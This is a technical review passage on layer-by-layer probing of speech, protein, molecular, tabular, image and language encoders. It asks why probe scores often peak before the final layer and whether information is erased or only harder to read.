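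Some of these curves show mutual information falling in the later layers, which seems to conflict with the theory that a transformer may lose no information. Pasad and colleagues estimated mutual information by sorting each layer's vectors into clusters and counting how often each cluster occurred with each phone. This measures only the information in the cluster number, which can't exceed the information in the vector, so the estimate can fall even if the vectors lose no information.

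Pasad and colleagues also warned that a fall in scores may be due to "de-localization". Attention can move information about a word to vectors at other positions, and a probe that reads only the vectors for that word's stretch of sound will miss it. The other two possibilities are that the encoder has erased the information or has kept it in a less readable form.

In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) trained wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT from scratch and probed all 12 transformer layers with a small neural network. *Where Does Timbre Hide* (2026) reports layer-by-layer probing results for speaker identity in several speech encoders, including WavLM. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-4-12B, a 48-layer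 language model that takes in raw sound without a separate speech encoder. Gemma is a decoder, a network built to generate text, so it is included for comparison.

| Model and property | Best layers | Top layers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, phoneme (F1) | about 0.75, layers 7–10 | about 0.72, layers 11–12 | Tanibata and colleagues |
| wav2vec 2.0, phoneme (F1) | 0.83, layer 8 | 0.69, layer 12 | Tanibata and colleagues |
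| wav2vec 2.0, stressed syllable (F1) | 0.88, layer 8 | 0.64, layers 11–12 | Tanibata and colleagues |
| WavLM, speaker (accuracy) | 96.5–97.7%, layers 0–4 | 75.7–76.5%, layers 9–12 | *Where Does Timbre Hide* |
| Gemma-4-12B, phone (F1) | 0.65, layer 11 | 0.08, layer 48 | Rahul and colleagues |
| Gemma-4-12B, speaker (accuracy) | 99.7%, layer 6 | 0.4%, layer 48 | Rahul and colleagues |

These falls are far larger than those for part-of-speech tagging. On stress, wav2vec 2.0's top layers fall most of the way back to 0.58, the best score of any layer after only 100 training steps. However, the stress test used less than five minutes of recordings. WavLM's speaker scores also depend on the dataset, falling only from 99.8 to 94.8 percent on another collection of recordings.

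*Where Does Timbre Hide* also tested speaker identification using only the 32 directions in which WavLM's vectors vary most. Layer 0 still gave 95.8 percent accuracy, but layer 12 dropped to 62.7 percent. Much of the speaker information in the full layer-12 vector must therefore lie in directions with little variation, which may be harder for a simple probe to use.

In Gemma, the probe's accuracy at identifying the speaker had fallen to 1.6 percent by layer 24. The probe read the average of all the vectors for a recording, so information moving between positions would hardly explain the drop. The speaker's gender remained readable through the deeper layers, so the drop was selective. Rahul and colleagues describe it as a decline in linear accessibility because they trained only linear probes.

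### Proteins and molecules: how often the final layer wins

Protein language models learn from proteins' amino acid chains much as BERT learns from sentences. Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues (2026), in *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models*, probed every layer of 13 such models on 15 tasks, leaving out some impractical combinations for a total of 186 model-task pairs. The final layer was the best in only 21 percent of these pairs with linear probes, and in 16 percent with a probe that predicts from the labels of the ten most similar proteins.

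The overall figure combines two kinds of task with different patterns. For properties of a whole protein, such as its solubility, scores typically rose steeply over the first few layers, peaked, and declined in the deepest layers. For properties of a single amino acid, such as the local shape of the chain around it, scores rose through almost the whole network, with at most a small drop at the end. Joeres and colleagues attribute the rising curves to the similarity between these tasks and the models' training task, which is also about single amino acids.

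Cutting off the layers above the best one improved scores by up to 37 percent compared with using the final layer. Joeres and colleagues also point out that comparing models at their final layers may rank them partly by how far each model's final layer is from its best one. Tenney, Xia and colleagues' results showed the same risk for BERT.

Pinto (2025), in *Unlocking Chemical Insights*, ran a similar sweep on five molecular encoders and 22 drug-related properties, such as toxicity and gut absorption. The probe was TabPFN, a pre-trained model for making predictions from small tables. An intermediate layer outperformed the final one in 81 percent of the 110 encoder-property pairs. Choosing the best intermediate layer improved scores by 5.4 percent on average and by up to 28.6 percent.

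The 81 percent is weaker evidence than it appears. The five encoders have 12, 15, 5, 5 and 4 layers. If the best layer were random, the final layer would score highest 1 time in 12 for the first encoder, 1 in 15 for the second, and so on, which averages 16 percent. An intermediate layer would score highest in the other 84 percent of cases. Each layer of a 30-layer model would score highest about 3 percent of the time by chance, so the 21 percent for proteins is a high share for a single layer. These percentages show little about whether the final layer is worse than a typical layer, and the size of the gap in scores matters more.

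For molecules, noise probably accounts for some of the gap too. The dataset on whether the liver enzyme CYP2C9 breaks down a drug, where the average gain was 19.8 percent, has only 666 molecules. For mutagenicity, with 7,255 molecules, an intermediate layer beat the final one in only two of the five encoders. But some of the effect seems real, because when Pinto trained each encoder further, up to a chosen layer, the layers that had done well when frozen tended to do well again, with a median correlation of 0.60. Both comparisons used the same test molecules, however.

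### Tables: later layers that keep earlier features

Tabular foundation models predict the missing labels in a table where only some rows are labeled. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough*, studied six of these models with a stricter test than an ordinary sweep. They trained a linear probe on one layer and applied it, unchanged, to the others. Probes transferred better from earlier layers to later ones than from later layers to earlier ones. Balef and colleagues conclude that later layers add new features while preserving the old ones.

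This is the clearest case against a general rule that encoders discard information with depth. An ordinary sweep trains a new probe at each layer, so it cannot show whether the information has changed form. If a probe trained at one layer still works several layers later, the information is still there in much the same form. The result fits the pattern in ResNet-50, because these models also learn to predict the labels used for probing.

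The curves differ even among tabular models. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that probe accuracy on TabPFNv2 stays near chance for most of the network, then jumps from 0.47 to 0.78 between layers 8 and 9. In TabICLv2, the vectors after the first block of the main network already gave 0.824, compared with 0.864 for the complete model.

Balef and colleagues got a different result for TabPFNv2. When they retrained each model's own output stage separately for each layer, early layers already supported good predictions in all six models. The two studies used different datasets and measures, so their numbers are not comparable. Still, a property that seems to appear suddenly at layer 9 with one probe may be detectable much earlier with another.

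### Reading a peak

A layer sweep shows that a given kind of probe reads a property more easily from one layer than from another. That may be all someone needs to know to choose vectors for a practical system. But the best layer's score tends to be too high when the researcher uses the same scores to choose the layer. Suppose that 12 layers all have a true accuracy of 80 percent and a researcher tests each on 500 examples. Each score has a standard error of 1.8 points, and if the errors are independent, the highest of the 12 will be 2.9 points too high on average. Real layers share their test examples, so their errors are correlated and the excess is smaller. Odonnat and colleagues call their best-layer results "oracle" gains because they require access to the test scores. Pinto's gains have the same bias. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the layer on separate data.

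In some sweeps, scores fall and then recover at later layers, which is evidence that the fall did not come from erased information. Tanibata and colleagues found that the pitch of the voice in wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT is easiest to read at layer 1, harder in the middle layers and easier again further up. The upper layers compute their vectors entirely from the layers below, so any information about pitch they contain must also have been present in the middle layers, taken as a whole. The same reasoning applies to the dip for phones in Pasad and colleagues' 24-layer model and to the mid-depth drop in language models' MTEB scores. When scores fall at the very top, no later layer can show whether the information survived, so other tests are needed to distinguish erased information from unreadable information.

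The peak also does not show where the property resides. Many peaks are broad. In Gemma, the score for speaker identity was within 5 percent of its best from layer 3 to layer 8, and the score for voicing (whether the vocal cords are vibrating) was within 5 percent of its best from layer 2 to layer 13. The peak's position also depends on the probe and the test data. In the protein models, the best layers for the two kinds of probe were typically two layers apart. Odonnat and colleagues trained classifiers on clean photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and tested them on increasingly corrupted versions. The best position moved to shallower layers as the corruption increased, even though the encoders and categories stayed the same.

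## Training comparisons: why later layers drop content

Training adjusts an encoder's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures the errors in its final output. If a property of the input makes no difference to that output, the last layer can drop it without raising the loss. Lower layers can drop less, because later layers compute the output from what the lower layers pass on. This is the usual explanation for probe scores that peak before the final layer. It implies that a network trained for a different task should lose different properties in its upper layers.

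The explanation is incomplete, though. If the loss does not depend on a property, it does not push the network to remove it, and residual connections carry earlier content upwards unless something cancels or swamps it. Something else must contribute to the loss of content, perhaps an objective that penalises the property or a tendency of training to squeeze vectors into a few directions. Alternatively, upper layers may lose little in general and do badly only on data unlike the training data.

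### One architecture trained for three tasks

In an early test, *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained three copies of a six-layer transformer from the same starting weights on the same English sentences. One learned to translate into German, one to predict the next word, and one to fill in masked words, as BERT does.

They then estimated how much information a word's vector carries about which word it is. For each layer, they collected vectors from 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted them into 10,000 clusters, and calculated the mutual information between cluster and token. In the next-word model, the mutual information fell steadily with depth. It fell much less in the translation model, whose encoder passes its output to a second network that still needs information about the source words. In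 the masked-word model, it fell through the lower layers and then recovered in the top two.

The recovery makes sense because this model has to output the word at that position. When Voita and colleagues replaced some input words with random ones, the top layers held less information about the replacement and more about the original word.

They also looked at grammatical labels that specify what a word combines with on its left and right. In the next-word model, the left-hand part of the label became more prominent in the lower layers, then faded as the model formed its prediction. This is close to what Tenney, Das and Pavlick meant by discarding.

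Like the cluster-based estimates for speech encoders, these estimates can miss part of what a vector holds. A second method, which checked whether a vector's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word, gave similar curves, but it has the same limitation because it mainly reflects what dominates the vectors. The comparison between tasks is more reliable because the network and the text were the same, so the differences must come from the training objective.

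The result is also evidence against a simple rule that content disappears towards the top. A model that learns to restore its input may do so in its last layers. This could explain why the upper layers of wav2vec 2.0, which is also trained on masked input, become more like the input again.

### Compression in image classifiers

Training can also compress a network's vectors in ways the task does not require. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers of several designs on small pictures and put a linear probe on every layer. In VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the probe on layer 7 reached 95 percent of the network's final accuracy. They called the layers up to this point the extractor and the rest the tunnel.

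The tunnel added little accuracy but changed the vectors considerably. The researchers counted the directions in which each layer's vectors varied, leaving out any whose singular value was below a thousandth of the largest. By the end of the tunnel, the count had dropped to roughly ten, the number of categories.

To measure the effect of this, they trained new probes on the frozen layers to recognise ten CIFAR-100 categories the network had never learned. In most experiments, accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and then fell along with the number of directions.

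The length of the tunnel depended on the training task. ResNet-34 reached 95 percent of its final accuracy at around layer 20 when trained on 10 categories, and at around layer 30 when trained on 100. Adding layers to a simple fully connected network lengthened only the tunnel. Both results suggest that a network builds the features it needs to predict its labels, then compresses the vectors in the remaining layers.

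In another experiment, Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five categories and then on five others, which reduced its performance on the first five. They put back the tunnel from the first round of training and retrained the classifier on top of it, but accuracy on the first five categories reached only 56.1 percent. A classifier attached directly to the extractor reached 74.4 percent. The tunnel had made useful features harder to recover, even for categories it had been trained on.

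These networks were small by current standards, and later work found that the effect is not universal. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 networks that varied in design, number of categories, image resolution and other factors. The last layer before the classifier kept less than 80 percent of the best layer's accuracy on unfamiliar datasets in 39 of the networks, and at least 95 percent in four.

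Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised the average from 64 to 78 percent. More categories and higher resolution also helped, while the choice between a transformer and a convolutional network mattered least. Among widely used networks trained on the standard ImageNet collection, Harun and colleagues found a tunnel only in ResNet-50. The 2023 study attributed the tunnel mainly to networks having more capacity than their task needs, but this played a minor role in the larger comparison, and narrow training data seems to be the more important cause.

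Some of the original researchers later changed the amount of compression while keeping the same images and categories. *Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2025) varied the temperature T, a number that divides the network's output scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. At a high temperature, the probabilities start out almost equal, and the network needs much larger scores to make a confident prediction. The researchers observed that successive layers then line up along a few shared directions. Growth along these directions multiplies from layer to layer, so these directions soon dominate the vectors.

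In ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, raising the temperature reduced the number of directions in the output scores from 947 to 128. On unfamiliar data, the final layer's accuracy was 5 percent below the best layer's before the change and 22 percent below it after. The categories and test data were the same, so neither can explain the larger gap. Temperature affects the whole course of training, so the comparison does not completely isolate compression, but it is the best evidence that compression contributes to the loss of content.

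Late compression probably doesn't explain a drop in probe scores near the top of a language model, because language models compress their vectors much earlier. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports that the vectors in Qwen2.5-7B are most compressed about 11 percent of the way through the network, while the model's preference for correct answers is clearest at about 74 percent. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* similarly reports that texts separate cleanly by meaning only after the vectors have begun to spread out again.

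### Cutting off the layers nearest the loss

Developers of image encoders removed the last layers before anyone had a good explanation for why this helped. SimCLR trains an encoder without labels. It makes two altered versions of each photograph, such as by cropping it or changing its colours, and the network learns to give the two versions similar vectors and other photographs different ones. During training, a small network called a projector sits on top of the encoder, and the loss applies to the projector's output. After training, the developers discard the projector and keep the encoder.

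*Guillotine Regularization* (Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) reports that, with a ResNet-50 encoder and a three-layer projector, linear probes on ImageNet scored up to 30 percentage points higher before the projector than after it. The training loss penalises any difference between the network's outputs for two versions of a photograph, which directly pushes the layers nearest the loss to remove information about colour and position.

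To test this explanation, Bordes and colleagues kept SimCLR's loss but changed which images counted as a pair. When they paired photographs from the same ImageNet category, the projector's output worked better than the encoder's for recognising those categories. When they paired each photograph with its nearest neighbours according to another encoder, the gap between the two outputs shrank on several tasks. The network and the photographs were the same, so this is strong evidence that the last layers specialise in their objective.

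They also trained a network on computer-generated images to predict how an object was rotated. Probes predicted rotation best at the last layer, but other properties, such as the position of the light, best three to five layers earlier. All the probes used the same kind of images, so unfamiliar data cannot explain the difference.

Perception Encoder shows a similar pattern within the encoder. Bolya and colleagues compared it with AIMv2, which learns to produce captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. AIMv2 did worse in its last layers at detecting and tracking objects, and DINOv2 at reading text in images. Perception Encoder's performance declined less towards the output on tasks closer to matching images with captions. The three models also differ in size and training data, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison that changes only the objective.

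Bolya and colleagues followed a smaller version of their encoder through a series of improvements to its training. Together, these raised the object-detection score at its best layer by almost 10 points out of 100, but the final layer stopped improving after the first change. A larger batch size and a new optimiser, both of which help the network fit its training objective, did not improve detection. The researchers suggest that the last six layers of this model act as a decoder that builds the summary needed for matching captions.

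They then connected three different layers of the largest encoder to a language model and trained the encoder further with each.

| Layer connected | Text, charts and documents | Captioning | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 65.5 | 112.8 | 75.4 |
| 47 | 65.9 | 115.7 | 76.6 |
| 50 (final) | 56.6 | 116.7 | 76.5 |

The final layer scored more than nine points lower on text, charts and documents, but slightly higher on captioning, the task closest to the original training. Further training had not fixed this weakness.

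For the final version, the researchers removed the encoder's last three layers and trained the rest with a language model on 70 million examples. The last remaining layer then performed best in every category of task they tested, including locating objects from a description, even though the new training data had no examples of that task. Removing the three layers explains part of this, but for tasks where performance had peaked before the new last layer, the new training objective must have moved the peak.

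### New images or a new question?

A probe's data can differ from the encoder's training data in its images, which may be of an unfamiliar kind, or in its labels, which may describe something the encoder was never trained to predict. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, changed the images but kept the prediction task the same.

One test used Waterbirds, a dataset in which most birds appear against a background that matches their type, so a classifier can do well by relying on the background. The score is the accuracy on the group of images that the classifier handles worst, such as waterbirds on land. A linear probe trained on the original images scored 79.4 percent on the last layer before the classifier and 86.7 percent one layer below. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, the corresponding scores were 56 percent at the last layer and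 82 percent at the best intermediate layer.

The Waterbirds results suggest that the last layer still had the relevant features. When Uselis and Oh trained the probes on images with the new mix of groups, the probes scored 93.9 and 94.0 percent on the two layers. The original images had led the last-layer probe to rely on the wrong features. A probe may therefore fail on unfamiliar images because of its training data.

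On a set of coloured digits, by contrast, a probe on the best intermediate layer of a ResNet still beat one on the last layer by 16.8 points when both had plenty of the new images to learn from, so the last layer was harder to read. In a vision transformer the gain was only 1.1 points. On four altered versions of ImageNet, with probes trained on ordinary images, the average gains were about 2 points or less. The large effects come mostly from convolutional networks trained on narrow datasets, as with the tunnel.

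In *Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (March 2026), Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues attributed poor final layers mainly to distribution shift, the difference between an encoder's training data and the data used for probing. They probed a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on 11 datasets, then trained the whole network further on each dataset and probed it again. Scores had fallen in the upper layers on the datasets they considered most shifted, but after the extra training, scores rose up to the final layer.

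The experiment does not show that the shift is the cause. Odonnat and colleagues did not measure the shift directly but inferred it from the network's accuracy after the extra training, so a dataset could count as shifted just because it was difficult. The extra training also taught the network the same categories that the probes had to predict. That alone could move the peak to the final layer, as in ResNet-50, even if the images had been familiar from the start.

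The November 2026 extension to more models is more cautious, describing its findings on distribution shift as observational rather than causal. In a new result that agrees with the work on tunnels, choosing the best place to probe reduced errors by 15.7 percent in the original vision transformers but by only 7.6 percent in DINOv3, the family trained on the most data. Model size made no significant difference. Odonnat and colleagues suggest that more extensive training leaves fewer images unfamiliar to the model, though the families also differ in design and objective.

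Specialisation has the strongest experimental support of the three explanations, because changing the objective changed the upper layers while the network and data stayed the same. The rotation experiment showed that a decline can occur without distribution shift. Distribution shift also cannot by itself explain why training at a higher temperature makes the decline worse on the same test data. It is better understood as exposing what has become hard to read from the upper layers. Compression is one way content can become hard to read, at least in image classifiers.

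### The place within a layer

Part of the apparent decline comes from probing each layer only at its end. A transformer's feedforward network first expands each vector, typically to four times its length, then applies an activation function that suppresses most negative numbers, and then shrinks the vector back. In the March study, the best probe score on CIFAR-10 images with speckle noise was 63.4 percent just after the activation function, compared with 59.8 percent at the ends of layers. On clean images, the best score was higher at the ends of layers, at 92.1 percent compared with 85.3 percent just after the activation function.

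Odonnat and colleagues suggest that the expansion separates features that are otherwise entangled. The longer vector also gives a linear probe about four times as many weights, so some of the gain may come from a more powerful probe.

The November study searched layers and positions within each layer together. The table shows how much of the largest possible gain over the usual final-layer probe each strategy achieved. The position is just after the activation function for image encoders and just after the second normalisation step for language models. The fixed choice uses the final layer for image encoders and the layer at 60 percent depth for language models.

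| Where the probe reads | Image encoders | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer, read at its end | 31.9% | 39.3% |
| Fixed layer, read at the position above | 41.9% | 86.0% |
| Best layer, read at the position above | 78.1% | 99.8% |

A fixed choice of layer and position did better than searching every layer at the usual position. Odonnat and colleagues picked these positions after seeing the test scores, so the advantage may be smaller on new models.

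For image encoders, the best place to probe was most often inside the final layer, shortly before its output. A low score at the end of the network therefore need not mean that the useful features disappeared many layers earlier. Under strong shift, the March study instead found that scores after the activation function fell sharply in the last layers. It tested a single model and read only the CLS token, an extra position whose vector summarizes the image, while the November study averaged the vectors of all the image patches. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

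## Is the information gone, or only harder to read?

When a probe's score falls in the upper layers, the encoder may have erased the property, stored it in a form the probe cannot use, or moved it to another position in the input. A layer sweep gives the same falling curve in all three cases.

### Giving the probe the word as well

A probe can predict most part-of-speech tags correctly from a vector that clearly identifies the word, as BERT's layer 0 does. A deeper layer may resolve ambiguous words like "play" but identify words less clearly, so its probe score can fall even though it has added information. Hewitt and colleagues describe the extreme case, a vector that holds only the tags that the word does not determine. An ordinary probe would score lower on this vector than on a fixed table of word vectors, because ambiguous words are fairly rare.

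The usual way to judge a layer is to compare it with a baseline B, such as the layer-0 vector:

Perf(layer) − Perf(B)

Here Perf is a probe's performance on held-back data. Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

Perf([B; layer]) − Perf([B; 0])

The brackets mean that the two vectors are joined end to end, and 0 is a vector of zeros that replaces the layer's vector. Since both probes receive the word's layer-0 vector, the difference between their scores doesn't depend on whether the layer repeats information already available from that vector. If Perf is the negative of the average penalty in bits, the difference estimates how much usable information the layer adds to the baseline.

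In the earlier three-bit example, linear probes extracted 0.311 bits from layer 1, 0.311 from layer 2 and 0.811 from both together. With layer 1 as the baseline, the usual method gives layer 2 a score of zero, while conditional probing gives it 0.5 bits.

Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to the two context-sensitive layers of ELMo, with layer 0 as the baseline and linear probes throughout.

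| Property | Usual method, layer 1 to layer 2 | Conditional probing, layer 1 to layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 to 0.16 bits | 0.22 to 0.20 bits |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 to 0.81 bits | 1.00 to 0.87 bits |
| Named entities | 0.24 to 0.23 bits | 0.25 to 0.24 bits |
| Sentiment | 0.18 to 0.13 bits | 0.17 to 0.13 bits |

Subtracting the usual score from the conditional one leaves Perf([B; layer]) − Perf(layer), which is the usable information that layer 0 has and the deeper layer lacks. For parts of speech, this difference rises from 0.02 bits at layer 1 to 0.04 at layer 2, which accounts for about half of the apparent decline. It accounts for only 0.05 bits of the 0.18-bit decline for grammatical relations, such as whether a noun is the subject of its verb, and for none of the decline for sentiment.

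These numbers are small. At layer 1, the conditional score for sentiment is 0.01 bits below the usual one. An extra input cannot reduce usable information, so this gap must come from imperfect training or limited data, and a difference of that size means little. The part-of-speech result is somewhat firmer, because a second, finer set of tags gave nearly the same figures.

In RoBERTa, a 12-layer encoder similar to BERT, probing one layer at a time shows part-of-speech information declining in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that only the information already available at layer 0 decays, while the rest stays readable much deeper into the network. For grammatical relations, conditioning narrows the differences between layers. It does not change the curves for named entities and sentiment.

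Conditional probing therefore shows which part of a property fades, but not whether that part is gone. Linear probes would give the same result whether the upper layers had lost the word or stored it in a more complicated form.

### Stronger probes

A more powerful probe can show that information about a property is still in the vector. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) repeats the familiar caution that such a probe may compute the property itself rather than read it directly from the vector. This matters less when the question is whether the encoder erased the property, because no computation on the vector can increase its mutual information with the property. If a probe predicts the property on new inputs better than chance, the vector must contain information about it. A powerful probe's failure proves much less, since another probe might succeed.

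*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) compared linear probes with small neural-network probes on 25 language models. Both predicted a word's dictionary form, or lexeme ("walk" for "walked"), and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. The table gives the linear probes' accuracy on English text.

| Model and property | Lowest layer | Halfway | Three quarters | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
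| BERT, 12 layers, lexeme | 85.8% | 66.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| BERT, 12 layers, inflection | 93.4% | 97.7% | 96.6% | 95.1% |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large, lexeme | 91.4% | 67.3% | 48.2% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, lexeme | 94.4% | 69.4% | 79.2% | 72.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, inflection | 93.6% | 96.3% | 97.2% | 94.8% |

Inflection stayed readable throughout, while the lexeme became much harder to read. Part of this contrast may come from the difficulty of the tasks, since there are far more lexemes than inflections and most errors involved rare words.

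Li and Subramani also trained probes on a control task that gave every distinct word form, such as "walked", a random label, so a probe could do well only by recognising the word form. In the 12-layer BERT, accuracy on the control task for lexemes fell from about 76 percent at the lowest layer to 41 percent at the final layer, a drop as large as that for real lexemes. The upper layers therefore seem to make the word form harder to read, which agrees with the conditional probing results.

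They conclude that the lexeme is stored in an increasingly non-linear form, but their stronger probes only weakly support this. These probes scored slightly higher than the linear ones at most depths, but their scores fell with depth in much the same way. Each also had only 64 hidden units. With far more than 64 lexemes to distinguish, probes that small cannot reproduce every linear probe, so they are a poor test of whether the information survives.

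Gemma gives better evidence that the information is only harder to read. Its lexeme accuracy fell by 25 points in the lower half of the network and then recovered by 10. Gemma is a decoder, so each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, which contain nothing about the word beyond what the preceding text makes predictable. Unless the word was split into several tokens, the information behind the recovery must have stayed in the word's own vector.

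Other comparisons of linear and non-linear probes have given mixed results. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports results from both kinds of probe for direction and orientation in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles text and images. Non-linear probes scored higher overall, but scores for both kinds rose up to layer 20 and fell over the last eight layers.

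*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes increasingly powerful methods for reading a language model's answer from its inner layers, tested on 72 combinations of model and task. The logit lens, which applies the model's own output stage to an inner layer, worked in 61 combinations. Adding a linear adjustment to it worked in one more. A small neural network worked in another five, so the answer must have been present there in a form the simpler methods missed. Every method failed in the last five, which leaves open whether those layers held the answer at all.

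### Reconstructing the text

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that decoder language models are almost surely injective, meaning that they map different prompts to different vectors and so lose no information about the text. The theorem assumes smooth components, random starting weights, a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and a finite number of gradient descent steps.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to each layer separately. The extension leaves out ReLU, an activation function that sets negative numbers to zero, as well as gradient clipping and low-precision arithmetic during training. Clipping and low precision are common in practice, so the theorem describes an idealised version of most real models.

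Experiments still support the claim that different prompts produce different vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts and found that the smallest distance between two last-position vectors in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the final layer. All three are well above 0.000001, their threshold for counting two vectors as identical. Von Strauss found that such distances grow largely because the vectors get longer, and that they stay roughly stable once rescaled, so the increase does not mean that deeper layers keep prompts further apart in any useful sense.

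Rounding activations can erase information. When von Strauss rounded the activations of Llama 3 and Qwen models to 4 bits, a small number of prompts ended up with identical vectors, mostly in deeper layers. Rounding to 8 bits produced no identical vectors.

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the input text from the vectors of a single layer. It runs the model on candidate first tokens until one produces the observed vector at the first position, then keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's vectors, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. A tenth of the prompts were random tokens, so guessing likely text cannot explain the result.

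Nikolaou and colleagues conclude from this that missing information is not why a probe fails. That seems right for whole layers of these models. But SIPIT reruns the lower layers on one guess after another, so we can't infer from its success how easily a probe could read a property from the same vectors.

SIPIT also needs the vector at every position. The theorem implies that the last position's vector is enough, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the text from that vector alone to future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) shows how hard this is. Badger froze several language models and trained a decoder, usually as large as the model itself, to reconstruct a text from the final layer's vector at the last position.

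| Model | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 24 layers | 40.2% | 11.6% | 6.0% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 34.8% | 11.2% | 5.3% |

The percentages are the share of tokens recovered. At 512 tokens, the trained models' vectors yielded hardly more than the 4.7 percent from a small untrained transformer.

A single vector can hold much more. Badger trained a small transformer to compress 512-token texts into one vector and regenerate them, and it recovered 43.3 percent of the tokens. When he froze its encoder and trained a new decoder, as he had for the language models, the new decoder recovered 33.5 percent. The method therefore underestimates what a vector holds, but not by enough to explain the 6 percent figure.

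These results do not contradict the injectivity theorem, which concerns only whether different texts get different vectors. Badger distinguishes between giving every text in a finite collection its own vector, which almost any language model does, and making the texts recoverable with a feasible amount of computing. He sets that amount at about 96 hours on one graphics processor. He argues that so little is recoverable because predicting the next token usually requires only a few of the earlier ones, so training does not push a model to keep the whole text readable at one position.

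### Reconstructing images

Image encoders allow a similar test. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) describes decoders that rebuild pictures from a frozen encoder's vectors, one per image patch. Reconstructions are scored by rFID, which compares their overall statistics with those of the originals, and lower is better. The score was 0.49 for DINOv2 and 0.16 for MAE, which learns by filling in missing patches. MAE clearly beat SD-VAE, an encoder built for reconstructing images. These results suggest that encoders like DINOv2 keep more pixel-level detail than many researchers had assumed.

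A good rFID does not mean each reconstruction is faithful, because a decoder trained on many images can fill gaps with plausible detail. *DecQ* (2026) shows DINOv2 reconstructions with altered background colours, written text and fine textures. With SigLIP2, which learns from images and captions, the decoder sometimes reproduced the general look of text but got its colours wrong. Some of this detail may be easier to recover with more layers. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) reports that combining the last several layers of a frozen encoder gave the best trade-off between reconstructing images and generating new ones.

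*Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) examines how much of its own input each layer of a convolutional network loses. A convolutional filter takes a small patch of the previous layer's output as its input. The researchers trained a linear decoder to reconstruct such patches from what the layer computed from them. Their score is the share of the patch's variance that the decoder recovered.

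In seven of nine ImageNet networks, the share fell from almost 100 percent at the first layer to between 10 and 40 percent at the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one position. To see how much of the loss came from training, Spiridonov and colleagues replaced each layer's weights with random ones and gave it the same patches. They included four more networks trained on small images. The trained layers did worse than the random ones in 10 of the 13 networks, but usually by little. On average, a network's trained layers did between 10 points worse and 4 points better than the random ones, so most of the loss does not depend on what the layer has learned.

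The number of outputs relative to the variety in the input predicted recovery better. Four layers of ResNet-50 each turn a patch of 1,152 numbers into 128 outputs, but recovery ranged from 38 to 85 percent and was highest where the patches varied along the fewest directions.

This also means a high score can occur even when little of the original image survives. In VGG16, recovery at the last layer was 98 percent after training on 10 categories and 75 percent after training on 100. Random weights gave almost the same difference, so the difference came from the patches the layers received. If earlier layers have already compressed the vectors into a few directions, as in the networks with "tunnels", little information remains for the last layer to lose.

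The scores are lower bounds, because larger decoders kept recovering more from the layers that compress their input most. Each score also covers only a single patch, decoded from the output at one position. Suppose a layer has 128 input channels, 128 output channels and filters covering three by three positions. It reduces each patch from 1,152 numbers to 128, but neighbouring patches overlap, so the layer as a whole outputs as many numbers as it receives. A decoder that read neighbouring outputs together might therefore recover much more.

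### One position and the whole layer

The same distinction matters for what seemed to be clear evidence of forgetting in language models. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b (*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, 2024). The probes used the vector at one position to predict the token at that position or at a nearby one.

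At the last token of a name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", probe accuracy for both the current token and the ones before it dropped sharply in the early layers, but it did not at other positions. The same pattern appeared in words split into several tokens, such as "northeastern", which Llama-2-7b splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means much alone. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model is replacing the separate tokens with a representation of the whole word or name.

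They call this erasure, but linear probes cannot establish that the information is gone. In a decoder, the vector at "Wars" depends only on the text up to that point, so "Wars" is the last position of its own shorter prompt. The injectivity theorem, in von Strauss's layer-by-layer form, therefore applies there too, and under its assumptions the vector still determines both tokens. The probes measured a loss of linear readability, possibly a very large one.

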